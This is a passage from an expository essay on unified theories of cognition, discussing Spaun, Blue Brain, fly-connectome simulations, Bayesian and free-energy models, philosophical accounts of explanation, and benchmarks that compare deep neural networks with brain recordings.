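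Later versions removed some of these limits. *BioSpaun* (2016) used more complex neurons. *Spaun 2.0* (Choo, 2018) expanded the model to about 6.6 million neurons and 12 tasks, and added colour images and the ability to follow general instructions. In a talk called *How to Build a Brain*, Eliasmith described a version that could sort images into over 1,000 categories and adjust to changes in how its arm moved.

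### Whether the neurons do any explaining

The main objection to Spaun is that its builders chose the binding operation and the rules before adding any neurons, then calculated connections that would carry them out. Stewart (2012), in *A Technical Overview of the Neural Engineering Framework*, calls the method a "neural compiler", like the programs that translate a programmer's instructions into machine code. The same method could presumably have put a different theory of memory into equally realistic neurons, so Spaun's success is only weak evidence that people's brains use circular convolution. Fodor and Pylyshyn had made a similar complaint about connectionist networks that merely implement a symbolic architecture.

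A commenter on The Brains Blog added that Spaun had no biologically plausible way of setting its connections. Eliasmith and colleagues answer that a realistic learning rule could produce the connections, and that they calculated them because it was more efficient. But in the published model, connections change only in the gambling task. And even if neurons could learn a given design, a growing brain might not arrive at it.

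A better answer is that neurons restrict what the design can do. Spaun's rules could run at any speed on an ordinary computer, but in neurons with realistic timing each step of counting takes 419 milliseconds, so the neurons help explain how long each step takes. They don't explain why counting further takes longer, because that would happen in any program that counts one step at a time, including the three-rule adding program described earlier. Eliasmith told Science News that this trend was the kind of thing "we couldn't program in", but Spaun's builders did program it in when they chose to make it add by counting.

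Simulated neurons also allow experiments that a purely symbolic model doesn't. In *Waterloo researchers create world's largest functioning model of the brain*, Eliasmith says that related models showed how the loss of neurons with age lowers scores on cognitive tests. Researchers could separate the contributions of the design and the neurons by running the same design without neurons and a rival design with them, and seeing which predictions change.

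### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

In 2005, Henry Markram of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne started the Blue Brain Project to reconstruct the brain from its cells upwards. The project began with a column of about 10,000 neurons in the cortex of a two-week-old rat. Miłkowski (2015), in *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations*, reports that it drew on around 15,000 experiments. Nobody had mapped the column's connections, so the modellers assigned them at random, and by one estimate the resulting pattern was about 74% accurate.

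In 2009, Markram said that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union adopted a much larger version of the plan in 2013 as the Human Brain Project, which was to last ten years and cost about €1 billion. Many neuroscientists had doubted it from the start. Waldrop's *$1.3B 'Brain in a Box' Project Faces Skepticism* describes a meeting of the Swiss Academy of Sciences where one neuroscientist called the proposal "crap".

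The dispute over the Human Brain Project became public in July 2014, when neuroscientists sent the European Commission an open letter, which hundreds eventually signed. They objected that the project was too narrow and badly run, and threatened to boycott it. The immediate cause was its leaders' decision to drop cognitive neuroscience from the core of the project, which would have removed much of the research on what the simulated brain was supposed to do. A mediation committee largely agreed with the critics in 2015, and the project changed its leadership and put more emphasis on shared tools.

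The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 without having simulated a human brain. It had produced detailed brain atlases, simulation software, computers with neuron-like circuits, and EBRAINS, a set of research services that continued after it. Einevoll, Destexhe and colleagues (2019), all members of the project, had described its goal as building general-purpose simulators that could run many different models. That goal is reasonable, and by that standard the project delivered something useful. But it is not what Markram had promised, and researchers who use the simulators still have to supply the theory themselves.

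Blue Brain continued until December 2024. It published a detailed simulation of a small piece of rat cortex in 2015, and Scientific American reported Eliasmith's criticism that the model captured little about how the brain works relative to its complexity. Markram replied that it was an imperfect first draft. He told Science News that Spaun "is not a brain model," and he thought it omitted too many properties of real neurons to reveal much about the brain's mechanics.

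Miłkowski asks what each model is supposed to explain. A mechanistic explanation shows how organised parts and their activities produce a phenomenon, so modellers must specify the phenomenon before they can decide which details to include. Spaun is meant to explain rapid switching between tasks. It is unclear what Blue Brain's column is meant to explain, because the column may have no more function of its own than an arbitrary slice of the gut. Adding detail can even make a model worse as an explanation if the model becomes as hard to understand as the brain.

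Biological detail helped when Blue Brain's researchers had a definite question. They used their model to investigate local field potentials, the electrical signals that electrodes pick up from many neurons at once. The simulation indicated that these signals are dominated by active currents, which flow through channels that open and close in the cell membrane. The traditional view was that they mostly reflected currents at synapses and the passive currents that follow. Spaun's neurons are too simple to investigate this question with. Miłkowski acknowledges that no available data could directly test whether Spaun's overall architecture is correct.

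### Simulations from complete wiring diagrams

Blue Brain had to guess its connections, but researchers now have complete maps for the fruit fly. In 2024, a consortium published the wiring of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a simulation. As Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the simulation was about as simple as possible. Every neuron had the same threshold and timing. The strength of each connection was its number of synapses multiplied by a single constant, with a minus sign for inhibitory connections. The researchers found the constant by trial and error. When they activated the neurons that detect sugar, activity spread to motor neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts to feed.

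This worked even though the map doesn't record how strong each synapse is, how long signals take or how the neurons differ electrically. Feeding may depend mostly on which neurons connect to which. That can't be true of every circuit, since the simulated lobster circuits with identical connections behaved very differently when their cells differed.

Another way to deal with the missing properties is to assume what the circuit is for. Also in 2024, researchers at the Janelia Research Campus in the United States and the University of Tübingen built a network from the wiring of the fly's visual system and, on the hypothesis that this system detects motion, trained it to detect moving objects in videos. The network then predicted the activity of each neuron. The predictions agreed with recordings from living flies, according to Xu Yue's *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (2026), a Chinese news report on the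 group's later work. This is some of the best evidence that biological detail and a theory of function are more useful together than separately.

Researchers next added a body. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system that September. The map has about 166,700 neurons (Popular AI, *Fruit fly brain AI is real*, 2026) and includes the nerve cord, which carries signals between the brain and the body. In November, Janelia researchers presented a model that connects a nerve-cord map to each of a simulated fly's 96 leg muscles and to thousands of bristles and other sensors. When they prompted the simulated fly to walk left or right, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord were active in ways similar to those in living flies making similar movements. Activating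 those neurons while the simulated fly walked forward made it turn.

Other demonstrations are harder to interpret. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems showed a simulated fly that walked and groomed itself, but Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) notes that it can't form memories because its connections are fixed. After the male map came out, people posted videos of fly brains playing computer games. Mineault found that most of those whose code he could locate did not show a full loop from the senses to movement. The fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had been overtrained on one track and made little use of the screen. Other projects had trained a flexible controller on top of the fly's wiring. Such a controller might do just as well on a scrambled version, and comparing the two would show how much the wiring contributes.

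Flies are also a favourable case. Mineault points out that their brains are wired very similarly from one fly to the next, whereas learning determines much of what the mammalian cortex does. A complete map of one person's brain would therefore mix the architecture that people share with what that person had learned.

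## One principle for the whole mind, and what makes an explanation unified

Spaun and the fly simulations start from parts and work towards behaviour. Some theories instead start from a mathematical principle that every mind should follow, whatever its parts. Miłkowski and Hohol (2021) count both such principles and theories of mechanisms, like Newell's, among the ways to unify cognitive science.

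### Bayesian models of cognition

A Bayesian model treats a mental task as inference. The modeller lists the hypotheses a person might consider, gives each a prior probability, and specifies how likely the evidence would be if each were true. Bayes' rule gives the conclusion an ideal reasoner would reach, and the modeller checks how close people come to it. In the late 1980s, Roger Shepard used this approach to explain how people generalise from one object to another. According to *Bayesian Models of Cognition* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he wanted a law that would hold for any intelligent organism anywhere in the universe.

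The best-known application is to combining the senses. Colombo and Hartmann's *Bayesian Cognitive Science, Unification, and Explanation* describes a 2002 experiment in which Ernst and Banks asked people to judge which of two objects was taller by sight, by touch or by both. The best estimate weights each sense by its reliability, which is one divided by the variance of its estimates. Suppose vision puts the height at 50 millimetres with a variance of 4, and touch puts it at 58 with a variance of 12. Vision then gets three times the weight of touch, so the best estimate is 52, and its variance is 3, lower than for either sense alone.

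Ernst and Banks measured the variance for sight and touch separately and used the results to predict the variance for both together. The prediction was very close, and people relied more on touch when the experimenters made the image noisier. This is good evidence for the model because the prediction came from separate measurements.

### The free-energy principle

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, proposed a much broader principle. Friston (2010) argued that several of the main theories of the brain describe it as optimising the same quantity, either value or its opposite, surprise. Surprise here is a measure of how improbable an observation is under a system's model of the world, −ln P(observation), and has nothing to do with feeling startled. The principle is that any system that holds itself together over time behaves as if it were lowering its free energy:

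F = KL(q, posterior) − ln P(observation)

In this equation, q is the system's current belief about the hidden causes of what it senses, and the posterior is the belief Bayes' rule would give. KL measures how far apart the two are. It is the sum of q × ln(q/posterior) over all possible causes. KL is never negative, so F is never lower than the surprise.

Suppose someone wakes up feeling cold. The heating is either off or on, with a prior probability of 0.5 each. The chance of feeling cold is 0.8 if it is off and 0.2 if it is on, so the overall chance of feeling cold is 0.5 and the surprise is 0.69. Bayes' rule gives a posterior of 0.8 for "off" and 0.2 for "on". If the person still believes the two are equally likely, KL is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2), or 0.22, and F is about 0.92. If the belief changes to match the posterior, KL falls to zero and F to 0.69.

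Using Bayes' rule directly would be easier with only two causes, but it becomes impractical with millions. F can still be useful then because it can be calculated without knowing the posterior. It is the sum, over all causes, of q ln(q/p), where p is the probability of that cause and the observation occurring together. In the example, p is 0.4 for "off" and 0.1 for "on", and the sum is again 0.92. A system can therefore adjust q step by step and keep the changes that lower F. Machine-learning researchers use the same quantity with the sign reversed.

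The theory describes perception as changing q in this way, and learning as changing the model itself. *Constructed Reality, Contested Priors* (2026) describes lasting prediction error as the signal that a model no longer fits and needs to change. After many cold mornings, the person might come to give "off" a prior of 0.9. Feeling cold then has a probability of 0.74, and the surprise is only 0.30.

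Action lowers surprise by changing the observation. Suppose the person's model instead gives "on" a prior of 0.9. Feeling cold now has a surprise of 1.35 and feeling warm has a surprise of 0.30, so the person can reduce surprise by turning on the heating. The theory chooses between plans using expected free energy, which averages over each plan's probable outcomes. A plan does well if it is likely to bring about the expected sensations or to reduce uncertainty, for example by checking the thermostat. *Predictions, distinctness, fecundity*, a defence of the principle, treats perception and action as the same process working in opposite directions, because perception changes beliefs to fit the world while action changes the world to fit beliefs.

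### Evidence for the principle

One argument for the free energy principle is its breadth. Colombo and Hartmann quote Friston's claim that "nearly every aspect" of the brain's anatomy and physiology begins to make sense in light of it. But if a theory of vision already accounts for the data, restating it in terms of free energy doesn't add evidence.

Predictive coding is easier to test. This hypothesis says the brain's layers exchange predictions and errors, with each layer predicting the activity of the one below. In 2003, theorists derived the error signals of predictive coding from free energy. If the uncertainty follows bell curves, lowering F means reducing prediction errors, with more weight on the reliable ones. In the height example, an error in vision would count three times as much as an equal error in touch. Recordings could show whether neurons carry such signals. But a scientist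 can accept predictive coding without accepting the free-energy principle, so a positive result would not establish that everything the brain does lowers F.

Supporters also cite DishBrain, an experiment inspired by the principle, in which researchers connected living neurons in a dish to a version of the video game Pong. A hit produced predictable stimulation and a miss produced random stimulation, so neurons that acted to avoid surprise should have improved at the game. *a reply to byrnes on the free energy principle* quotes the researchers' report of apparent learning within five minutes. However, the score could have improved even if the neurons had no model of the game, because random stimulation might have disrupted whatever activity led to a miss, while predictable stimulation left successful activity alone.

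### Does the principle rule anything out?

The main objection is that the principle can fit any behaviour. If the person in the cold room turns on the heating, researchers can say the person expected warmth, and if the person stays in bed shivering, they can say the person expected cold. Critics also ask why people don't sit in a dark, silent room, where nothing surprising would happen. Defenders answer that humans expect food, light and company, so the dark room would soon become very surprising. That is reasonable, but the explanation now depends on what people are assumed to expect. Unless researchers can measure those expectations separately from the behaviour, they can always choose ones that match what the person did.

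The principle doesn't name a mechanism either. *Design, Cups, and Blankets. A Free-Energy-Principle-Based Approach to Product Design* (2026) presents its claims about adaptive behaviour as true of any system, whatever it is made of. A computer program and a brain could both lower F, but by completely different steps. Robertson, Kiverstein and Kirchhoff describe how a theory of brain function grew into an attempt to explain how all living things resist disorder. Because the principle also covers bacteria, it can't explain much about what is special to human thought.

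Many defenders reply that the principle was never meant to be tested by itself. Andrews regards it as a modelling language, distinct from the models that scientists build with it. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) acknowledges that generality is the main complaint against the principle, but describes active inference, the theory of how systems carry it out, as falsifiable. Researchers have begun looking for experiments that would distinguish active inference from other theories of cognition.

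One such principle in physics is the principle of least action, according to which objects follow paths that minimise a quantity called action (strictly, paths whose action barely changes if they are altered slightly). Physicists can't test this until they specify how to calculate the action. *Thoughts on the Falsifiability of the Free Energy Principle* (2020), a blog post, compares least action with an invented "Principle of Prime Action", under which the action is always a prime number. Someone could find a formula that makes this true of any path, but it would be contrived, whereas the formulas for least action are simple. By this standard, the free-energy principle is useful if simple assumptions about what people expect lead to correct predictions in many tasks.

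*The life cycle of scientific principles* (2025) argues that scientists can assess a principle by testing the theories that satisfy it. If many of those theories remain untested, the failure of one may not count for much against the principle. The free-energy principle is compatible with an enormous number of models, so a model's failure hardly damages it and a model's success hardly supports it, especially if someone could have built the successful model without it. The forum post about DishBrain was a reply to Steven Byrnes, who had so far found every specific claim about the brain's algorithms easier to discuss without mentioning free energy.

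Michael Kirchhoff raised a different problem in his 2025 book *The Idealized Mind*, arguing that explaining the brain through probabilistic inference requires idealising it, much as a physicist might treat a cow as a sphere. In *Response to Karl Friston*, he addresses Friston's question of whether the free-energy account contains any "spherical cows". If it does, its equations could still predict behaviour well, but that would not show that the brain contains probabilities.

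### Explaining by deriving many facts from few patterns

Even if the free-energy principle led to correct predictions about perception, learning and action, a defender would need two premises to conclude that it explained the mind. The first is that explaining means deriving many facts from a few patterns of argument, and the second is that the principle supplies such a pattern.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher defended the first premise in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989). He defines an argument pattern as a template with blanks and instructions for filling them. In his account, the best explanations belong to the set of arguments that derives the most conclusions from the fewest patterns. The patterns must also be stringent, meaning that the instructions limit what can go in the blanks. Without that limit, one pattern could "explain" everything.

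After learning something, people forget it quickly at first, then more slowly. Anderson's equation for memory activation in ACT-R predicts this pattern, and the same template applies to phone numbers, French words and street names. The template also rules out some patterns. Orr and colleagues point out that no serious theory of cognition allows memories of events to become more available as time passes.

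A free-energy template might be that memories change in whatever way lowers F, given the person's model of the world. A model in which old facts are rarely useful predicts ordinary forgetting, while one in which they become more useful over time predicts that memories strengthen with age. Almost any model can fill that blank in the template, so the template isn't stringent, and the second premise fails by Kitcher's own standard. A researcher could repair the template by measuring how quickly information stops being useful in daily life and using that rate in the model.

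Kitcher's premise has its own difficulty, which philosophers usually illustrate with a flagpole. The height of the pole and the sun's angle explain the length of the pole's shadow. Someone can also calculate the height from the shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Similarly, a psychologist could infer from a person's slow answer that they last used a fact months ago, but the slow answer doesn't explain why they stopped using it.

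The obvious response is that causes explain effects and not the other way round. Kitcher accepts that a pole's height causes its shadow, but he thinks people's views about causes come from the patterns that best organise their knowledge. People explain a pole's height by how someone built it, which also works for poles that cast no shadow, so they don't need a second pattern based on shadows. Critics think this reverses the real order. Miłkowski (2016) reports in *Unification Strategies in Cognitive Science* that Kitcher claimed the idea of a basic mechanism makes no sense apart from a system that traces as much as possible to as few mechanisms as possible. Stuart Glennan replied that one can easily imagine a world with a great many basic mechanisms. This reply is strong, particularly for brains, because nothing about evolution required the number to be small.

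### Explaining by describing parts

Mechanists hold that to explain how a system does something, a theory has to describe the parts and activities that do it. In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, Kaplan and Craver (2011) argue that a model in neuroscience explains a phenomenon only if there is a plausible mapping from elements of the model to elements of the mechanism, and that without one the model merely redescribes the phenomenon.

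Michael Rescorla and James Woodward objected that this would disqualify many good explanations. A Bayesian model can explain why someone saw a shape as convex from the pattern of light and the person's past experience, even if it leaves out the neurons. The ideal gas law can explain why a balloon expanded without reference to molecules.

Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, answer that these examples confuse two questions. If someone heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops, the gas law helps explain why, because the heating was a cause. But the law can't explain why gases expand when heated, since that is what it states. To explain the expansion, a physicist has to describe the molecules.

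The same distinction applies to forgetting. If someone asks why Anna can't remember a phone number, a good answer is that she last used it a year ago and memories fade with disuse. Anderson's equation describes this fading more precisely but doesn't explain why it happens. His argument that old facts are less likely to be needed gives a reason why fading would be useful, and perhaps why evolution favoured it. It still doesn't describe what happens in Anna's brain. The connections between her neurons may have weakened, or newer numbers may be interfering with her recall.

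Philosophers also disagree about what the requirement demands. Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, takes Kaplan and Craver to hold that a model explains more as it includes more mechanistic detail. Siegel and Craver deny this, saying that a model needs only some information about the mechanism. Critics had some reason for their reading, because the 2011 article says that models explain "to the extent, and only to the extent" that they reveal causal structure. The later version is more plausible, because adding another molecule to a model of forgetting seems unlikely to improve it every time.

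Ross's own example is harder for mechanists. As their input increases, neurons with different molecular machinery can begin firing in the same way. Mathematicians have shown that detailed models of these cells reduce to the same simple equations, which explains why the molecular differences don't matter to this behavior. A description of one cell's parts would not explain why so many different cells behave alike.

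Forgetting could work in a similar way. Suppose a memory consists of three equal groups of traces, which lose half their strength in 1, 10 and 100 days. About 19% of the total strength disappears on the first day, but only about 3% of what remains disappears between day 10 and day 11. Forgetting slows down because the fragile traces fade first. This happens whether the traces are connections, cells or whole networks. It would even happen if each group of traces belonged to different people and a psychologist averaged their results, which Newell warned against.

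Mechanists could accept this explanation. Siegel and Craver allow a model to leave out particular neural parts if it captures how the mechanism is organised, and a mixture of short-lived and long-lived traces is a kind of organisation. But the model would have to be right about where the mixture is. If each person's memories faded at a single rate and forgetting slowed down only in the group average, the model would explain the average curve but not any individual's memory. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much a theorist may leave out, which depends on the question the theorist is trying to answer.

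### One equation and many mechanisms

Colombo and Hartmann argue that a shared equation need not point to a shared mechanism, though some supporters of Bayesian models hope it does. The rule for combining sight and touch also describes how people combine two visual cues to judge a surface's slant, and how they correct a reaching movement using blurred feedback and past experience.

The principle also describes groups of people. In a 2001 study, groups of three to ten people had to decide whether a display contained a signal. A model that weighted each member's judgement by their reliability predicted the groups' performance well, except that performance tended to fall as groups grew, which the researchers attributed to members making less effort. In a 2010 study, pairs with similar abilities came close to the ideal. Pairs with very different abilities gave too much weight to the less reliable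 person, and a different equation fitted their results better.

Two people in conversation and a set of neurons combining sight and touch work by different mechanisms. The equation fits both because it is the best way to combine independent estimates whose errors follow bell curves, so any system that does this well will behave similarly. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) extends the point by fitting natural selection, Bayesian updating and Friston's free-energy models into one mathematical form, which does not imply that a population of moths and a human brain have the same parts.

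The scientists who ran the sensory experiments were often careful about this. One team said they could only guess at the mechanism, and another treated the visual system as a black box. Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann (2018) go further in *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind* and deny that the Bayesian approach is simpler or more unifying than its alternatives.

Colombo and Hartmann still think Bayesian models can help researchers find mechanisms. If the same model predicts behaviour in several tasks, researchers can reasonably look for features that the neural mechanisms share, such as a way for groups of neurons to represent uncertainty. Some philosophers object that a model that narrows the search already conveys information about the mechanism, and so counts as a partial explanation. That may be too generous, because the equation for forgetting might lead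 someone to look for traces with different lifetimes but would be just as accurate if no such traces existed.

### Unifying and integrating

Miłkowski distinguishes two aims that philosophers often treat as one. Integrating explanations means combining them so that they are consistent with each other, while unifying them means replacing them with something simpler and more general, whose parts are relevant to one another. Anderson and Lebiere drew a similar distinction when they called ACT-R integrated and Soar unitary.

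Miłkowski's example of integration without unification combines two theories of memory. One describes how the hippocampus stores a map of an animal's surroundings. The other, by Alan Baddeley, describes how people briefly hold information in mind. Both use the term "working memory", but with different meanings. They could both be true, and a textbook could present them together, but neither would help explain the other.

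He calls the extreme case a "monstrous" theory, following the philosopher Ioannis Votsis. The parts of such a theory have no consequences in common, so evidence for one is irrelevant to the others. Suppose psychologists found that phone numbers fade from memory because connections weaken, while faces fade because similar faces interfere. A theory that only listed both facts would be correct but monstrous. If connections weakened because new memories reused them, a single process could account for both. This explanation would also make a new prediction, that learning new phone numbers should speed up the loss of old ones.

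Miłkowski considers unification useful to pursue but not necessary for a good explanation. If phone numbers and faces are forgotten for different reasons, a list of those reasons is better than an elegant theory that is false. He points out that behaviourists used simplicity as a reason to deny that animals have mental maps. More recently, researchers used mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey acts and when it watches a similar action, to explain empathy, language and the understanding of other people's actions. If mirror neurons were responsible for understanding actions, damage to them should impair that understanding, but according to the neuroscientist Gregory Hickok, it does not. One mechanism can serve many abilities, but researchers need separate evidence for each.

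### Several theories at once

Pluralists think cognitive science may always need several theories, because the mind might consist of partly independent systems, as Minsky and Arbib suspected, and because different questions need different simplifications. *Integration Without Integrated Models* argues that researchers can use models that contradict each other to build a consistent understanding, as long as they know which conclusions are safe to draw from each.

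For example, one model of forgetting might assume that memories fade but never interfere with each other, and another that they interfere but never fade. Taken literally, the models can't both be right. If both predict that people forget more slowly after extra practice, that prediction probably doesn't depend on either simplification. Where they disagree, such as on whether sleeping after learning protects a memory by preventing interference, an experiment can show which simplification leads to the wrong prediction. *Two kinds of explanatory integration in cognitive science* also rejects the view that only combinations of mechanistic explanations count as integration, and defends combining mechanistic explanations with psychological and dynamical ones.

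Pluralism is convincing as a description of how scientists work, but it can make it too easy to leave theories unconnected. Newell's demand that theories of different abilities fit together still applies to tasks that combine abilities, such as typing a phone number from memory. A pluralist can keep separate models of memory and typing for other purposes, but has to connect them to explain how someone types the number.

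Recent authors disagree about what should connect the theories. In arguing against Centaur, Orr and colleagues (2025) insisted that mechanism is the foundation of cognitive theory. *Nested Episodic State Topology (NEST)* (Ishant, 2026) instead proposes a common language that describes beliefs, events and the contents of working memory as networks of labelled links, and includes translations of Soar, ACT-R and the Common Model. Ishant thinks two theories can seem incompatible just because they use different formal systems, and presents the language as a basis for later empirical work.

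A common language could show that two theories of forgetting make the same claim in different words, or exactly where they differ, but not which is right. In Ishant's networks, a fading memory might be a node whose activation falls over time. The networks allow it to fall at any rate and for any reason, so a theory of forgetting still has to specify both.

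## Deep neural networks compared with brain recordings, 2014 to 2026

Spaun's builders decided in advance what its neurons would represent. Engineers who build a deep (many-layered) neural network choose only its structure, task and training data, and training sets the weights. In the 2010s, neuroscientists found that the internal activity of networks trained to recognise objects predicted recordings from the visual cortex better than earlier models did. Some now hope to build unified models of whole domains, such as vision and language, in this way.

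### How to score a network

Researchers show the same pictures to an animal and a network, and record the activity of the animal's neurons and the network's units. For each neuron, they fit a linear mapping, which predicts the neuron's responses from a weighted sum of the units' activity. They then test the mapping on new pictures and divide its accuracy by the noise ceiling, the highest accuracy possible given the noise in the recordings.

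Suppose a network has two units. One picture activates only the first unit, at a level of 2, and the neuron fires 40 times a second. Another activates only the second unit, at 3, and the neuron fires 30 times a second. Weights of 20 and 10 fit both pictures, and give these predictions for four new ones:

| New picture | First unit | Second unit | Predicted rate | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
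| Car | 0 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Chair | 1 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Face | 1 | 1 | 30 | 40 |
| Plane | 1 | 2 | 40 | 30 |

The correlation between the predicted and recorded rates is 0.6. No model could reach 1, because the neuron responds a little differently to the same picture each time. Researchers can estimate how much of the variation is noise by repeating pictures. If noise makes up 36% of the variation, the highest possible correlation is √0.64, or 0.8, and the network scores 0.6/0.8, or 75%.

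Some researchers square the correlations to get the share of the explainable variance that the network predicts. The same network then scores 0.36/0.64, or 56%. Percentages from different studies are therefore comparable only if the researchers used the same formula.

### Predicting the visual cortex

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), Yamins, Hong and colleagues showed two macaques 5,760 pictures of animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables. They varied the size, position and angle of the objects and put them on unrelated backgrounds, which made the pictures hard for computers to classify. They recorded from 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the brain's main pathway for recognising objects, and 128 in V4, a middle stage.

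The researchers first compared thousands of small networks. Those that were better at sorting the pictures into categories tended to predict IT better, with a correlation of 0.55 among networks chosen at random and 0.78 among networks optimised for sorting. The networks that sorted best predicted IT as well as networks that the researchers had selected for predicting IT.

Yamins and colleagues then built a larger network, choosing its design using images of other objects and backgrounds. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model, and the layer below predicted 51.7% in V4. They used no brain data to build the network and fitted only the final weighted sums to the recordings.

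The network predicted IT responses better than a hypothetical model given the correct label for every picture, which hardly predicted V4 at all. The researchers made this comparison because IT neurons respond partly to categories, so knowing the labels might have been enough to predict their responses. Yamins and colleagues concluded that the need to recognise objects and a structure of successive layers had together shaped this part of the brain. Like Marr's account of the cash register, this explains the machinery partly by its purpose.

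Some later scores are higher. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* found noise-corrected correlations of 0.95 for V4 and 0.88 for IT, using the network layer that best fitted each area. The squared correlations are about 90% and 77%.

### Brain-Score

A network that predicts one set of recordings may fail on another. Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2020), in *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence*, compared vision researchers to people who each feel one part of an elephant. As a remedy, they proposed Brain-Score, a platform that runs every network through the same large set of experiments. Orr and colleagues consider the elephant comparison an exact parallel to Newell's 1973 complaint.

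To take part, a network has to accept images as input, consist of neuron-like parts, and attempt the same tasks as the people or animals it is compared with. Its builders also have to specify which layer corresponds to which brain area. The overall score in the first version weighted every benchmark equally. This scoring scheme resembles the cognitive decathlon that Vere had proposed for theories like Soar, except that its tests include comparisons with brain recordings.

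Schrimpf and colleagues knew that modellers might tune their networks to the benchmarks. They suggested limiting how often each modeller could submit and continually adding new benchmarks. If a network "overfitted" enough benchmarks and still did well on the newest ones, they would gladly consider that a success.

They did not require a model to be simple or easy to understand, since they doubted that an accurate model of the brain would be either. The drawback, which they acknowledged, is that a modeller can't tell from a low score what to change. They thought modellers would have to combine theoretical ideas with trial and error.

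Brain-Score was still in use in 2026, when *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* compared its scores for 12 networks with a measure of texture perception. By then, Brain-Score reported separate scores for behaviour and several brain areas, as well as a combined score.

### Predicting responses to language

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) applied the same method to 43 language models. GPT2-xl, a version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, performed best overall.

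| Recordings | Noise ceiling | Score of GPT2-xl |
|---|---|---|
| fMRI while people read short passages | 0.32 | Close to 100% |
| Electrodes on the brain while people read sentences | 0.17 | Close to 100% |
| fMRI while people listened to five-minute stories | 0.20 | 32% |

A model can score 100% while explaining little of the variation in the brain's responses to language, because these ceilings are very low. A correlation of 0.32 corresponds to about 10% of the variation in the recordings, and a correlation of 0.17 to about 3%. The score treats the rest as noise. For the stories, the correlation was about 0.06. The ceiling for recordings from IT can be as high as 0.82, partly because experimenters show a monkey each picture dozens of times, whereas people in language experiments usually encounter each sentence once. Schrimpf and colleagues said that a lack of good recordings was one of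 the main limits on this research.

Their main conclusion was that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction. Models that were better at predicting the next word in a text had higher brain scores (a correlation of 0.44) and more accurately predicted how long people spend reading each word (0.67). Performance on other language tasks, such as judging grammar, showed no such correlation.

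A correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in brain scores between models. An untrained GPT2-xl, with random weights, can't predict words, but it still scored about 51% on average once the researchers had fitted the linear mapping. Random word codes of the same size scored below 15%, so having many units was not enough. Schrimpf and colleagues suggested that the structure of these models, which blends information from neighbouring words, captures something about how people process language. That may be right, but it means that much of the score is not evidence that the brain predicts words.

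### Experiments that networks fail

*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) argued that benchmarks like these ignore most of what psychologists have learned about vision. To find out whether people recognise objects by shape or by texture, a psychologist changes one and keeps the other the same. Most benchmarks instead average results over pictures that differ in many ways at once. One of Brain-Score's behavioural datasets came from experiments that compared conditions, such as photographs and line drawings, but the platform averaged over these too. For a similar reason, Newell had warned against averaging over methods.

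Networks often fail controlled experiments in ways that people don't:

- **Texture:** People shown a cat with the skin of an elephant say it is a cat. One network called it an elephant, with 63.9% confidence, and didn't have "cat" among its top three answers.
- **Overall shape:** Networks can recognise some silhouettes. They do worse when small jagged edges disrupt the outline than when someone rearranges the parts, while people find the rearranged version harder.
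- **Relations between parts:** If a line moves from above another line to below it, people usually notice that the object has changed. Networks didn't, even after training on such relations.
- **Adversarial images:** Some patterns that look meaningless to people can make a network more than 99% confident that it sees a familiar object.

A network can also score high on similarity to the brain for the wrong reasons. Marin Dujmović and colleagues trained a network on photographs with an added patch of pixels whose position indicated the object's category, and the network learned to use the small patch. They then compared the network with macaque IT by checking whether the same pairs of pictures produced similar activity in both. When they placed patches close together for categories that were similar in IT, the network matched IT about as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs did.

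This is good evidence that a network can match the brain without recognising objects as the brain does. It doesn't show that ordinary networks get their scores this way, since the researchers positioned the patches to produce the match. But networks do use texture as a shortcut, and texture and shape usually go together in natural photographs.

Bowers and colleagues also pointed out that some of the scores depended on very little data. At the time, the IT benchmarks used only three monkeys and two very similar sets of pictures. One network ranked in the top 10 on one benchmark for V1, the first visual area of the cortex, with a score of 0.783, but outside the top 110 on another V1 benchmark, with a score of 0.245.

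### The defenders' reply

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with commentaries. In one of these, *Let's move forward*, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023) insisted that a theory of vision has to work on actual images. They said deep networks were not perfect models but that Bowers and colleagues had not offered a better one. Citing Newell's 1973 paper, they called it illusory to expect separate explanations, each covering a tiny fraction of possible images, to lead to a general model of vision.

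They also began turning the experiments on Bowers and colleagues' list into benchmarks. On one test of shape perception, some networks already matched people as closely as the noise in the human data allowed. Two of the other papers had tested networks without collecting human data, and three used measurements, such as response times, that no standard method could predict from a network.

In their response, included in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023), Bowers and colleagues said they did not want researchers to give up on deep networks. They thought other models deserved attention too, even ones that can't identify realistic images, an ability they called "a perk, not a barrier to entry". JIM, for example, can't process photographs. It recognises simple line drawings from their parts and the relations between the parts, and it accounts for people's sensitivity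 to those relations, which standard deep networks don't.

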